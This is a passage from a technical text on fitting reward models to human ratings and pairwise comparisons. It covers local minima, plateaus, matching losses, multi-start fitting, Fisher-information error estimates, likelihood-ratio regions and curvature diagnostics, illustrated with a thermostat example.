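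Damping is essential for neural networks with few labels. With 60 ratings and 4,096 weights, JᵀJ has rank at most 60, so the Gauss–Newton equation has no unique solution. Damping adds μI to JᵀJ, which makes the solution unique. The damped step equals −Jᵀ(JJᵀ + μI)⁻¹e, so computing it requires solving only a 60-by-60 system. When there are many ratings as well as many weights, this system is also large. Hoang and Lewis instead search within a small set of directions, chosen from the gradient, recent steps and estimates of the curvature.

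For comparisons, the corresponding method keeps the first term of the second derivative given earlier, ℓ″(z)(dz/dθ)², and drops the other term, which can be negative. The matrix to invert then has no negative eigenvalues, so damping works as before.

Hoang and Lewis prove that their method converges to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, if the loss is smooth enough and their other conditions hold. Theorems of this kind don't determine which stationary point the method reaches, so they don't rule out the poor minimum at 2.74.

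### How many minima can there be?

We can look for local minima in a one-parameter model by plotting its error, but we can't do this when there are many parameters, so it helps to know how severe the problem can be. The simplest case is a single neuron, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs, w·x, and passes the sum through a fixed function φ. A common choice for φ is the logistic function, which is S-shaped and runs from 0 to 1.

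Auer, Herbster and Warmuth prove in *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons* that this neuron's squared loss on n ratings of outcomes with d inputs can have ⌊n/d⌋ᵈ local minima. For 60 ratings and ten inputs, that is 6¹⁰, or about 60 million.

Their construction starts with one input and adds ratings one at a time. Because φ is bounded, each rating's squared error becomes flat when the weight is large. Each new input is chosen so large that the new rating's error has a minimum close to w = 0 and is flat at all the older minima. The older minima therefore remain, just as 0.45 and 2.74 remained after the third rating in the single-peak example. Two ratings are enough to see the effect. Ratings of 0.55 at x = 10 and 0.25 at x = 0.7 give one minimum near w = 0.01, with a sum of squares of about 0.06, and another near w = −1.57, with a sum of about 0.30.

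The one-dimensional example extends to d inputs by using outcomes in which only one input is nonzero. The total error is then a sum of d separate functions, one per weight. Choosing a minimum of each function gives a minimum of the total error, so the number of minima of the total error is the product of the numbers for the separate functions.

This result describes a worst case and requires ratings that the neuron cannot fit exactly. Auer and colleagues show that if some weight vector fits every rating and φ is monotone, there are no bad minima. Real ratings are noisy, so one neuron will rarely fit them all, but the paper leaves open whether natural data ever produce exponentially many minima. The guarantee for exact data does not extend to the single-peak model, because its prediction rises and then falls as θ increases. A single rating can give that model two minima, as the earlier example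 with a rating of 0.61 showed.

Having many local minima is a problem mainly when most of them are bad, as in a case that Safran and Shamir (2015) construct in *On the Quality of the Initial Basin in Overspecified Neural Networks*. Their neuron uses the ReLU function, max(0, z). With one input x and weight w, it predicts a rating of max(0, wx). Suppose the data are two ratings, 0.2 at x = 0.5 and 1 at x = −1. With w = −1 the neuron predicts 0 and 1, and the average squared error is 0.02. With w = 0.4 it predicts 0.2 and 0, and the error is 0.5. Both weights are local minima, and the sign of the starting weight determines which one the search reaches.

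Copying this pair of ratings onto each of d inputs gives 2ᵈ minima, only one of them the best. A random start has the right sign on each input with probability 1/2, so it typically gets about half the signs wrong and ends with an error of about 0.26. With 20 inputs, a 95% chance of finding the best minimum takes about 3.1 million random starts. Repeating the fit from random starts works well if a reasonable share of them succeed, but it is impractical here because that share shrinks exponentially with the number of inputs.

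Both constructions use special data. *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2017) finds bad minima in a more ordinary setting. Later work describes that setting as networks of 6 to 20 units with normally distributed inputs. The loss is averaged over the whole input distribution, so even unlimited data would not remove these minima.

### Matching the loss to the output

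For a single neuron there is a complete cure, as long as φ is increasing. Auer and colleagues replace squared error with a matching loss:

L(y, ŷ) = ∫ (φ(z) − y) dz, from z = φ⁻¹(y) to z = φ⁻¹(ŷ)

where ŷ = φ(w·x) is the prediction. The gradient with respect to w is simply (φ(w·x) − y)x. The second derivative in any direction v is φ′(w·x)(v·x)², which is never negative because φ is increasing. The total loss is therefore convex whatever the ratings are, and the exponentially many minima disappear.

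In *Worst-Case Loss Bounds for Single Neurons*, Helmbold et al. (1995) show that the matching loss is squared error when φ is the identity and entropic loss (log loss or cross-entropy) when φ is the logistic function. *Agnostically Learning Single-Index Models using Omnipredictors* (2023) notes that minimizing a matching loss finds the model closest to the truth, in a suitable measure of distance, even when no model of this form is exactly right.

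The Bradley–Terry loss is a matching loss. It pairs a logistic choice probability with log loss, which makes the fit convex when the reward is linear. Minimizing the squared difference between the answers and the predicted probabilities would lose this convexity. It would also barely correct the model where its predictions were most wrong. If the model gives the observed choice a probability of only 1%, the slope of the loss with respect to the reward difference (at β = 1) is 0.99 in size for log loss but only 0.02 for squared error.

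For ratings, the choice of loss is less clear. If the noise is normal, least squares is the maximum-likelihood method. A matching loss weights the errors differently, so its estimate can be noisier, but it still leads to the right weights with enough data if the ratings are right on average. The single-peak model has no matching loss because its output is not an increasing function of a weighted sum. Taking logarithms would turn the peak into a parabola, but a rating of 0.00 has no logarithm.

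### Why a hidden layer removes the cure

A matching loss is convex in the value passed to the final function. In a network with a hidden layer, that value depends on products of output weights and hidden units' outputs, so the loss is no longer convex in the weights.

Choosing a different loss can't make the problem convex in the network's weights. Swapping two different hidden units in a well-fitted network changes the weights but not the predictions, so the loss stays the same. If the loss were convex, the average of the original and swapped weights would fit at least as well. But in that average the two units have identical weights and act as a single unit, so the network fits worse if it needed both.

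A nonconvex function does not always have bad local minima. Ding, Li and Sun (2019), in *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations*, give (1 − vw)² as an example of one that has none. It is zero whenever vw = 1, so the best solutions form two separate branches, one with both weights positive and one with both negative. Between them, at v = w = 0, the value is 1. This point is a saddle, where the function rises in some directions and falls in others, so a search can leave it.

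### Redundant units, local minima and plateaus

Fukumizu and Amari (1999), in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, show how a hidden layer can create bad minima without any specially built data. They study networks of the form

f(x) = v₀ + Σⱼ vⱼ tanh(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

We can build a network of the current size from the best network with one hidden unit fewer by splitting one of its units into two copies. The copies keep the original input weights and have output weights λv and (1 − λ)v, where v was the original output weight. For every λ, the larger network makes the same predictions as the smaller one, and the gradient of its loss is zero because each derivative is a multiple of one that was already zero in the smaller network. So the smaller network's best fit becomes a line of stationary points in the larger one.

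Some of those points can be local minima. Fukumizu and Amari derive a matrix from the prediction errors and the curvature of the split unit. If all its eigenvalues are positive, the points with λ between 0 and 1 are local minima and the others are saddles. If all are negative, the points with λ between 0 and 1 are saddles and the others are local minima. If the signs are mixed, every point on the line is a saddle.

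They checked the theory by fitting a network with two hidden units to 100 data points that required both units. They fitted a single unit, split it in half and tried a million random points very close to the result. All had a higher error, as expected around a local minimum.

In another simulation, Fukumizu and Amari started a network with three hidden units close to one of these minima and updated its weights after each example. The error hardly changed for about 50,000 passes through the data, then fell steeply. The random movement from single-example updates had carried the weights along the line until they reached a saddle and could escape. Fukumizu and Amari found such minima only for some data sets and starting values. In many other cases the eigenvalues had mixed signs, so the line consisted only of saddles.

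The splitting argument applies to any loss that depends on the weights only through the predicted rewards, so the lines of stationary points also occur when a network learns from comparisons.

This plateau differs from the one in the single-peak example. Moving along Fukumizu and Amari's line doesn't change the predicted reward for any outcome, and a better fit exists beyond the line, so more training can help. On the single-peak plateau, θ = 7 and θ = 10 fit the two ratings equally well but predict rewards of 1.00 and 0.01 for a room at 25 °C. More training won't help there, and the engineer needs another answer from the rater. To tell the two plateaus apart, the engineer can move the weights along the flat direction and check whether the predictions for unrated outcomes change.

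A third kind of flatness comes from the hidden units. O'Leary-Roseberry and Ghattas (2020) point out in *Ill-Posedness and Optimization Geometry for Nonlinear Neural Network Training* that many activation functions and their derivatives are zero or nearly zero over a large range. If every hidden unit is in that range for every example, the search gets no signal. With random weights centred on zero, the chance that all r units are on the negative side for a given input is 2⁻ʳ. This is 1 in 32 for five units and negligible for 64, so starting with every unit inactive is mainly a problem for very small networks.

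### Harmless copies and real alternatives

Most of a neural network's minima may be copies of others, so counting them greatly exaggerates the problem. Reordering the hidden units leaves the predictions unchanged. With tanh units, so does reversing the sign of all the weights into and out of a unit. It doesn't matter which of these equivalent solutions a search finds. A single hidden layer of five tanh units has 5! × 2⁵ = 3,840 equivalent versions of each solution, and a layer of 64 has more than 10¹⁰⁸.

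Two fits therefore agree when they predict similar rewards, and the distance between their weights is a poor measure of this. Rewards learned from comparisons may also differ by a constant that the comparisons don't determine. Subtracting each model's average reward over the query pool removes this constant. Comparing choice probabilities instead of rewards also avoids the problem.

In the single-peak example, θ = 0.45 and θ = 8 give opposite orders for 49 of the 55 pairs of whole-degree temperatures. Their sums of squares differ by only 0.09, so we cannot tell from the two ratings which value is right.

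### Why wide networks usually fit

Wide neural networks usually reach a low training loss despite these local minima, and several results help to explain why.

Adding hidden units makes a random start more likely to land in a good region. Safran and Shamir show this by replacing the single neuron in their own bad example with a layer of n neurons. For each of the d inputs, only one of the neurons has to start with suitable signs. A random start then has a probability of at least 1 − 2d(3/4)ⁿ of landing in a region that contains a solution as good as any available to a network of that width. With 20 inputs, 24 hidden units are enough for a 95% chance, whereas a single neuron needed millions of starts. The bound covers only the starting region, and gradient descent could still leave it.

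Safran and Shamir also prove that, under fairly mild conditions, close to half or more of random starting points have a path to a global minimum along which the loss always decreases. This holds even for deep networks, but a local search may not find the path.

A very wide network can usually fit the ratings without training its hidden layers. If the last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are ratings, then for almost any random hidden weights, some choice of output weights usually fits every rating exactly, and finding it is a linear problem. Zhou and Biyik's networks had 64 units in the last hidden layer, so they could typically fit any 64 ratings this way.

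Some theorems rule out bad local minima entirely, but they change the network or restrict the data. In *Adding One Neuron Can Eliminate All Bad Local Minima*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2018) take networks that sort inputs into two classes and add one exponential neuron, a·exp(w·x + b), to the output and a penalty on a² to the loss. Every local minimum of the new loss is then a global minimum, where the extra neuron outputs zero. The theorem assumes a particular kind of smooth loss and data that the original network can classify perfectly, but the second assumption is unnecessary if the loss is convex. The theorem does not guarantee that the search reaches a minimum, because the loss can keep falling while the weights grow without limit.

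Liang, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Loss Surface of Neural Networks for Binary Classification*, reach a similar result without the extra neuron. They require a smooth version of the hinge loss, part of the network to have activation functions that are increasing and strictly convex, and classes that are either linearly separable or lie in different subspaces. They also give counterexamples where these conditions fail. A comparison is a two-class problem, but the prediction is a difference between two rewards, so neither theorem applies directly to a reward network.

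### Width does not remove every minimum

For almost any input values and most smooth activation functions, Ding and colleagues construct target values that give the squared loss a bad local minimum, no matter how wide or deep the network is. This disproves a long-accepted theorem that a network with one hidden layer has no bad local minima if it has at least as many units as examples. Their construction requires at least three examples, at least two units in the last hidden layer, and few input variables compared with the number of examples. With 60 ratings, it allows up to nine input variables.

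This result requires target values chosen to suit the inputs, and random noise would almost never produce them. A further theorem partly removes this limitation. For networks with one input and one hidden layer of sigmoid (logistic) units, trained on more than five examples, bad minima exist for a range of target values that has positive probability. For ReLU and other activation functions with a straight segment, they exist for almost all data, provided that every hidden layer is wider than the input. Ding and colleagues also prove that suitable networks have no bad minima when there are only one or two examples, so tests on tiny data sets can miss the problem.

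A bad minimum can exist without training often finding it, and Ding and colleagues say that wide networks need not be hard to train. They argue that an absence of bad minima cannot explain why training works. A rival explanation is that gradient descent provably reaches a global minimum if the network is wide enough. But the number of neurons these proofs require grows at least as the sixth power of the number of examples. For 60 examples, 60⁶ is about 47 billion. The proofs also rely on the weights barely moving from their starting values, and experiments suggest that practical networks don't learn this way.

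So we cannot tell from the theory how likely a small reward network fitted to a few dozen labels is to end up in a bad local minimum. The only way to find out is to fit the same data from many starting points.

### Low training loss with few labels

A network that can fit any 64 ratings can also fit 64 random numbers, so zero training loss is almost no evidence that its predicted rewards are right. Safran and Shamir likewise warn that networks with more units than examples will almost invariably overfit.

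When each temperature has only one rating, the thermostat model with a separate value for each temperature overfits because it matches every rating exactly, including the noise.

When many sets of weights fit perfectly, the search procedure determines which one the engineer gets. O'Leary-Roseberry and Ghattas describe training as ill-posed for this reason. They show that the global minimum need not be an isolated point, and that small changes in the data can then move the solution a long way. Penalizing the weights or stopping training early makes the result more stable but can also bias it, and it is difficult to choose how large the penalty should be or when to stop.

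Better optimization can make predictions worse if it lets the model fit more of the noise. The choice between fits should therefore be based on answers that were not used in the search, as in Katz and colleagues' driving study. With few labels, this check is noisy. For example, at 75% accuracy on 20 held-out comparisons, the standard error is about 10 percentage points.

### How many starts?

If each random start reaches the best fit with probability p, the chance that all n starts miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For at least a 95% chance that one or more starts reach it, n must be at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p).

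| Chance that one start succeeds | Starts needed for 95% |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 29 |
| 0.05 | 59 |
| 0.01 | 299 |

In the example with two ratings, each start has a probability p = 0.21 of reaching the best fit, so 14 starts find it about 96% of the time. In a real problem p is unknown, and the results give only a rough estimate of it. If six of 14 starts reach the same lowest loss, the search is probably reliable. If only one reaches it, there may be a better fit that none of them found. When a minimum attracts only 5% of starts, all 14 will miss it almost half the time.

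### A procedure for fitting

1. **Scale the inputs.** Subtract the mean of each input and divide by its standard deviation. A tanh unit with a weight of 1 that receives a temperature of 20 has a slope of about 10⁻¹⁷, so it cannot learn. After scaling, most inputs lie between −2 and 2, where the slope is useful.

2. **Use a grid if there are only one or two parameters.** For the thermostat, computing S(θ) at 101 evenly spaced values takes no time and shows all three regions. With three parameters the same grid has about a million points, which is still practical for a simple formula. Beyond that, use random starts.

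3. **Run at least 14 random starts, and more if they disagree.** Use Levenberg–Marquardt for ratings and small models, and gradient methods for large networks. Record the starting point, the final loss and the predictions. If the final parameters simply follow the starting ones while the loss stays the same, the search is on a plateau. Within the query loop, the previous fit can be one of the starts, but it should not be the only one.

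4. **Add a penalty that reflects a real expectation.** Suppose that people's favourites are known to cluster around 23 °C with a standard deviation of 3 °C. This adds 0.0044(θ − 5)² to S(θ) and tilts the plateau. A search from θ = 8 now moves to a minimum at 6.4, with a total of 0.102. The other good fit moves to 0.53, with a total of 0.090. The two are now almost equally likely. The tilt comes entirely from the assumption about people in general, so a person with an unusual favourite would need more answers to overcome it.

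5. **Widen the network if the starts reach very different training losses.** Double the number of hidden units and repeat. If the losses become low and similar, the narrow network was hard to search. Then adjust the penalty using held-out answers, because the wider network can also fit more noise. If the training loss is already low from every start, extra width solves no search problem.

6. **Discard the fits that the answers clearly reject.** A reasonable first cut keeps every fit whose sum of squares is within 4σ² of the lowest, or whose Bradley–Terry loss is within 2. Both limits correspond to a likelihood at least 14% of the best. In the example with two ratings, the limit is 0.16, which removes the minimum at 2.74 and keeps the plateau. When a penalty is in use, apply the same limit to the penalized totals.

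7. **Compare the remaining fits on the query pool.** For each pair of fits, compute the typical difference between their predicted choice probabilities, and the share of questions on which they favour different options. Fits that agree everywhere are copies for practical purposes, so keep one. If they disagree, keep them all, even if one has a slightly lower loss, and look at the questions that divide them. For θ = 0.45 and θ = 8, a rating at 26 °C would do: one fit predicts 0.00 and the other 1.00.

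## Estimating the error of the fitted model

After fitting a model, the engineer needs to know how far its predicted rewards may be from the true ones. The standard estimate of this error uses only the slopes of the predictions at the best fit. It works well when there are many answers and one clear minimum, but it can be badly wrong when there are few answers and the model is nonlinear. In the example with two ratings, it gives an interval for the favourite temperature that ends more than five degrees below the true value.

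### The local estimate

Write ∇r(x) for the vector of derivatives of the predicted reward r(x; θ) with respect to the parameters. For one rating y, the derivative of the log-likelihood is

(y − r(x; θ)) ∇r(x)/σ²

Statisticians call this derivative the score. At the true θ, y − r(x; θ) is pure noise with variance σ², so the score has mean zero and covariance ∇r(x)∇r(x)ᵀ/σ². This covariance is the rating's Fisher information. For independent ratings the information adds up to

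M(θ) = (1/σ²) Σᵢ ∇r(xᵢ)∇r(xᵢ)ᵀ

For a comparison, let p be the probability that the person chooses a over b, and let g = ∇r(a) − ∇r(b). The score is β(1 − p)g if a wins and −βpg if b wins. Its mean is again zero, and its covariance is β²[p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p²]ggᵀ, which simplifies to β²p(1 − p)ggᵀ. Summing over comparisons gives

M(θ) = β² Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) gᵢgᵢᵀ

Let s be the total score at the true parameter θ*. The total score is zero at the best fit θ̂. If it changes roughly linearly between θ* and θ̂, then s ≈ M(θ̂ − θ*), where M is the information matrix, so the error θ̂ − θ* is about M⁻¹s. Since s has covariance M, the error has covariance of about M⁻¹MM⁻¹ = M⁻¹. Because θ* is unknown, the engineer computes M at θ̂.

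*Singularities Affect Dynamics of Learning in Neuromanifolds* (Amari, Park and Ozeki, 2006) states the classical theorem behind this estimate. No unbiased estimator can have a smaller covariance than M⁻¹. With many answers, the maximum-likelihood fit reaches this bound and its errors are normally distributed.

The single-peak example has only one parameter, so M is a number and the standard error is 1/√M. Suppose the favourite is 22 °C.

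| Answer | Fisher information | Standard error from this answer alone |
|---|---|---|
| Rating at 22 °C | 0 | unlimited |
| Rating at 23 °C | 9.2 | 0.33 °C |
| Rating at 24 °C | 1.8 | 0.74 °C |
| Comparison of 21 and 23 °C | 3.3 | 0.55 °C |
| Comparison of 23 and 24 °C | 0.16 | 2.5 °C |

A rating at the peak gives no information about the favourite temperature because the curve is flat there, so a slight shift in the favourite hardly changes the predicted rating. Comparing 21 and 23 °C is informative because such a shift raises the reward of one temperature and lowers that of the other.

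Because of the factor p(1 − p), predictable comparisons provide almost no information. For two outcomes whose rewards differ by 1, β²p(1 − p) is 0.41 at β = 3 but only 0.005 at β = 10. In a related result, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) notes that the number of comparisons needed for maximum likelihood estimation under the Bradley–Terry model can grow exponentially with the largest reward.

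### From parameters to reward differences

Engineers usually care about predictions more than parameters. Near the fit, a small parameter error changes the predicted difference r(a) − r(b) by about g times that error, so the variance of the predicted difference is

gᵀM⁻¹g

Suppose the person has rated 21 °C twice and 23 °C twice, and the best fit for their favourite temperature is 22 °C. The information is 4 × 9.2 = 36.8, so the standard error of the favourite is 0.16 °C. For 23 °C against 24 °C, g is 0.34, so the predicted difference of 0.47 has a standard error of 0.055. The 95% interval for the probability that the person prefers 23 °C is 75% to 85%, found by taking 1.96 standard errors either side of the predicted difference, multiplying both ends by β and converting them to probabilities.

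The same uncertainty about the favourite affects other pairs differently. The predicted difference in reward between 21 and 23 °C is zero with a standard error of 0.20, because one reward rises and the other falls as the favourite shifts. Between 27 and 28 °C the standard error is only a few millionths, because both rewards are close to zero for any favourite near 22 °C.

The local estimate depends on four assumptions:

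- **The right basin.** The search found the minimum that belongs to the truth.
- **An invertible matrix.** The answers constrain every parameter direction.
- **Little curvature.** Predictions change almost linearly with the parameters over the width of the interval.
- **A correct model.** Some value of θ reproduces the person's reward, and the noise is independent and of the assumed size.

The straight-line thermostat model violates the last assumption. After 1,100 ratings, the formula gives its predictions a typical standard error of 0.009, but their actual error is 0.32. This kind of violation can show up in the residuals (the differences between ratings and predictions). Here the residuals have a standard deviation of about 0.38, while repeated ratings of the same room vary by only 0.2.

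If the form of the model is right but the assumed noise is wrong, a common correction is the sandwich estimate of the parameters' covariance, H⁻¹VH⁻¹. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log-likelihood. V is computed from the actual answers by multiplying the gradient of each answer's log-likelihood by its transpose and summing the results. The sandwich estimate still assumes that different answers have independent noise, and it does not measure the error floor.

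### When the fit is in the wrong basin

For the two ratings that gave θ = 0.45, the slopes of the predictions are 0.47 at 20 °C and 0.006 at 22 °C. The information is therefore 0.217/0.04 = 5.4 and the standard error is 0.43. The local 95% interval is 0.45 ± 0.84, or about 17.6 to 19.3 °C, which does not contain the true favourite of 25 °C.

The errors in the predictions are worse. At 25 °C, where the true reward is 1, the fitted model predicts a reward of almost exactly zero, with a standard error of about one billionth.

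A local interval assumes that the loss keeps rising on both sides of the fit. A likelihood-ratio region instead compares the actual loss at every candidate value, near or far. Twice the log-likelihood gap between the best fit and the truth follows roughly a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, which exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. The region therefore contains every θ for which

S(θ) ≤ S(θ̂) + 3.84σ²

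For the two ratings, the limit is 0.154. The region has two pieces, one from 0 to about 1.1 and the other from about 5.7 to 10. The second piece includes the true value of 7.

Suppose a person's favourite temperature is 25 °C, and they rate rooms at 20 and 22 °C many times. From each new pair of ratings, the engineer computes a local interval around the best fit and a likelihood-ratio region. The local interval would miss 25 °C in nearly half of the cases, and the likelihood-ratio region would miss it in about 5%.

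The local interval is still unreliable when the search starts on the plateau. At θ = 8 the information is so small that the standard error is 149 °C. A standard error this large reasonably indicates that nearby values fit equally well, but the interval also includes the poor minimum at 2.74, which is clearly inconsistent with the ratings.

Pázman and Pronzato (2014), in *Optimum Design Accounting for the Global Nonlinear Behavior of the Model*, explain that two distant parameter values can predict almost the same measurements, so a small change in the noise can make the estimate jump from one to the other. Here the predicted ratings are 0.30 and 0.00 for θ = 0.45, and 0.00 and 0.01 for θ = 7. The two pairs of predictions differ by only 1.5 standard deviations of the noise.

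The check takes little work if the engineer has kept the fits from all the random starts:

1. Take the lowest loss from any start as the reference. For ratings, the allowance above it is 3.84σ². For the Bradley–Terry loss it is 1.92. The rounded limits used earlier to discard fits, 4σ² and 2, are nearly the same.
2. With one or two parameters, compute the loss on a grid. For one parameter, keep every value within the allowance. A joint region for two parameters needs a larger allowance, 5.99σ² or 3.00.
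3. With more parameters, choose a prediction that matters, such as r(a) − r(b). Fix it at a trial value, refit everything else and record the loss. Repeat this over a range of trial values and keep those within the one-parameter allowance. For a network, a strong penalty on the distance from the trial value does the fixing.
4. Start each refit from several of the kept fits. Starting only from the best one would usually explore only its own basin.
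5. Report all the pieces. Replacing two pieces by their average would put the thermostat's favourite in the middle, where the fit is poor.

The check gives a range from 0 to 1 for the predicted reward at 25 °C, so the two ratings do not constrain that reward at all.

The same thing happens with a single comparison. If the person picks 20 °C over 22 °C, the best fit is θ = 1.8, where the two rewards differ most. The slope of the difference with respect to θ is zero there, so the Fisher information is also zero and the local formula gives no finite interval. The likelihood check excludes only favourites between about 21.6 and 23.0 °C. Its 95% level is only a rough guide after one answer, but the result sensibly reflects how little we learn from that answer.

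### When the matrix has no inverse

M⁻¹ exists only if the answers constrain every direction in parameter space. Sixty answers cannot do this for 4,096 weights, which is also why the Gauss–Newton equation has no unique solution.

Even a linear model can have this problem. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the weight of a constant feature cancels out of every comparison. The engineer can drop that feature.

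In a neural network the problem can remain with unlimited data. Fukumizu, in *Active Learning in Multilayer Perceptrons*, studied networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, fitted to ratings with normal noise. He assumed that the inputs follow a continuous distribution that is positive everywhere. His theorem is that the information matrix is singular (has no inverse) if and only if at least one of these conditions holds:

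- A hidden unit has zero weight on every input, so its output is constant.
- A hidden unit has zero output weight, so it has no effect.
- Two hidden units have the same input weights and bias, or exactly opposite ones.

In each case the network has a redundant unit, so a smaller network could make the same predictions. The case of two identical units is the split unit described earlier, where the ratings determine only the sum of the output weights. The theorem also establishes that there are no other causes, which is the harder part to prove.

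The result also holds for comparisons if the engineer first removes the output bias, which cancels from every difference. It does not hold for ReLU networks, because doubling a unit's input weights and bias and halving its output weight leaves the predictions unchanged. The information matrix is therefore always singular, even when every unit is needed.

### Undetermined parameters and accurate predictions

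If Mv = 0 for some direction v, the predicted reward of every queried outcome, or the predicted difference for every queried comparison, has zero slope along v. As with the two kinds of plateau described earlier, moving along v is harmless if it only shifts weight between identical units, and the parameter error can then be unlimited while the reward error stays small. Moving along v is harmful if it changes predictions for outcomes the person has not judged.

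The variance formula can still be used when some directions have no information, provided g has no component along any of them. The engineer can then replace M⁻¹ with the pseudoinverse, which inverts M only in the directions that do have information. If g does have a component along a direction without information, the answers do not constrain that prediction, and any finite error bar comes from a penalty or a prior.

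Singular matrices cause a more serious problem than a failed inversion. When the true reward needs fewer hidden units than the model has, the estimated weights no longer approach a normal distribution, even with unlimited data. Amari and colleagues give the simplest case, a single unit that predicts v·tanh(w·x). If the true function is zero, then v = 0 fits with any w, and w = 0 fits with any v. The correct parameters therefore form two crossing sets, with no single point for a normal distribution to centre on. The network's predictions still approach the true function.

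The likelihood-ratio check also no longer has a valid fixed cut-off. Fukumizu, in *Likelihood Ratio of Unidentifiable Models and Multilayer Neural Networks*, proves this for tanh networks with one input and at least one redundant unit, under normal or logistic noise. As the number of answers n grows, the best fit's log-likelihood exceeds that of the true function by more than any fixed amount, with probability approaching one. A region that includes only functions with log-likelihood within 1.92 of the best fit's therefore becomes increasingly likely to exclude the true function. With two or more redundant units, the excess can grow at least as fast as log n.

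Redundant units can raise the log-likelihood by more than the allowance because they can fit noise in many separate places. Two of them can form a narrow bump anywhere along the input, and the search puts the bump where it best matches the noise. Choosing the best of m independent places raises the log-likelihood by about log m, which for 100 places is 4.6, more than twice the allowance. A penalty on large weights limits this effect because narrow bumps need steep units, which have large weights.

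Fukumizu's remedy in the earlier paper is to remove redundant units during training. His procedure deletes a unit whose output hardly varies and adds its constant contribution to the bias. It also deletes units that contribute negligibly and merges two units whose outputs are nearly equal or nearly mirror images. The threshold for "nearly" is a constant divided by the number of ratings, so it shrinks as data accumulate.

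Once the matrix is invertible, the expected squared error of the predicted rewards is approximately

(σ²/n) Tr[M_test M_query⁻¹]

where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The two matrices are the average information per rating under the test distribution and under the query distribution. If those distributions are the same, the trace is the number of parameters k and the error is kσ²/n, the same term as in the error-floor formula. If they differ, outcomes that are common in the test but rare among the queries can make the error much larger.

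Bayesian prediction, which averages over the posterior instead of picking one fit, can even benefit from a singularity. In *The Effect of Singularities in a Learning Machine*, Watanabe and Amari compare two ways to write a weighted sum of N fixed features. The ordinary version has a separate weight wⱼ for each feature, and its expected error, measured as an average loss in log-likelihood, is N/(2n). In the layered version, each weight is a product abⱼ. If the true function is zero, the layered version's expected error is 1/(2n).

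When the true function is close to zero but not equal to it, the layered version always has the smaller error with four or more features (N ≥ 4), but with two or three it can have the larger error at some distances from zero. Amari and colleagues attribute the advantage to a smooth prior over the weights, which puts a very high density on functions that a smaller network can represent because so many weight values produce each of them.

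This result does not guarantee that a single maximum-likelihood fit will predict well, because such a fit can overfit the noise as just described. The engineer also cannot estimate the prediction error by adding a penalty for each parameter to the training loss. Amari and colleagues note that the usual criteria of this kind, AIC and BIC, rely on normally distributed estimates and are not justified when units are redundant.

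### Curvature, and what it misses

Even if the matrix is invertible and the fit is in the right basin, the local interval can have the wrong shape, because it is computed by approximating a curve with a straight line. Bates and Watts proposed two measures of this error in 1980.

They treat the predicted ratings for all queried outcomes as one point. With two ratings, the point traces a curve in a plane as θ changes. The local formula assumes that this curve is straight and that equal steps in θ move the point by equal distances. Intrinsic curvature measures how much the curve bends, and parameter-effects curvature measures how uneven the steps are. Both are scaled by the noise. Choosing a different parameter can reduce the parameter-effects curvature but doesn't change the intrinsic curvature.

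With one parameter, the two curvatures can be computed from the first and second derivatives of the point with respect to θ. The second derivative has a part along the path and a part at right angles to it. Dividing the length of each part by the squared length of the first derivative, then multiplying by σ, gives the parameter-effects curvature for the part along the path and the intrinsic curvature for the part at right angles. At θ = 0.45 these are 0.39 and 0.014. Multiplying them by 1.96, to cover the width of a 95% interval, gives 0.76 and 0.03.

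Software packages use different thresholds for excessive curvature. R Documentation's *Relative Curvature Measures for Non-Linear Regression* mentions a threshold of 0.3, while the cut-off in the package documentation by Riazoshams (2014) corresponds to 1 on this scale. The parameter-effects value of 0.76 is between the two thresholds, and the intrinsic value is well below both.

Computing the loss at both ends of the local interval tests the straight-line approximation directly. If the approximation were right, S would be 0.154 at both ends. It is 0.06 at the cold end and 0.23 at the warm end, so the interval should extend further at the cold end and less far at the warm end. Expressing the uncertainty in terms of the predicted rating at 20 °C, 0.30 ± 0.39, removes nearly all of this distortion. The same check works for comparisons, where the loss should rise by 1.92 at each end.

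For models with several parameters, a single curvature may not show which of them is affected. *Curvatures for Parameter Subsets in Nonlinear Regression* (Cook and Goldberg, 1986) extends the measures to chosen subsets, so the engineer can judge the interval for a single parameter. Hougaard's measure of skewness is another option. SAS's *Measures of Nonlinearity and Diagnostics* treats a parameter as very close to linear when the absolute skewness is below 0.1, and as quite nonlinear when it is above 1.

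None of these measures reveals the second piece of the likelihood region, because they all use derivatives at the fit. The curve's shape near θ = 0.45 doesn't indicate that it returns to almost the same point at θ = 7. The interval is more than five degrees from the true value, even though the intrinsic curvature of 0.014 looks excellent.

Pázman and Pronzato make the same point with a model whose predictions trace most of a circle as θ goes from 0 to 1. The information is the same at every θ, and the curvature, which is one over the radius, can be arbitrarily small. But the two ends of the arc are close together. If the arc covers 99% of the circle and the noise's standard deviation is 3% of the radius, the scaled curvature is only 0.03, yet the predictions at θ = 0 and θ = 1 are just two standard deviations apart.

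They propose a measure that includes distant parameter values. It is the smallest ratio, over all alternatives θ′, of the average squared difference in predictions to the squared distance between θ′ and θ̂. In a linear model, this equals the smallest eigenvalue of the information matrix per measurement, with σ set to 1. In the thermostat example, it is about 220 times smaller than the local value, a clear warning that the data may not distinguish θ̂ from a distant alternative.

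### Error rates for deep reward models

An interval for each weight of a deep network would be of little use even if the engineer could compute one. Another line of theory bounds the error of the whole reward function. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) prove such bounds for comparisons in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*. The model ranks a finite set of responses to each prompt, and they bound its regret, the average shortfall in reward over prompts.

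The first of the bound's two stages concerns the squared reward error, averaged over prompts. Let N be the number of comparisons, d the number of inputs, and m the smoothness of the true reward (roughly, how many derivatives it has). For a suitably sized ReLU network, this error shrinks at least as fast as N^(−m/(d+2m)), apart from logarithmic factors.

The constant in the error bound can be large. It is inversely proportional to the smallest value that p(1 − p) can take, so a wide range of rewards weakens the bound. It also depends on which pairs of options people compare. If they compare eleven options only in a chain, each with the next, the bound on the squared error is about 25 times larger than if they compare all pairs equally often.

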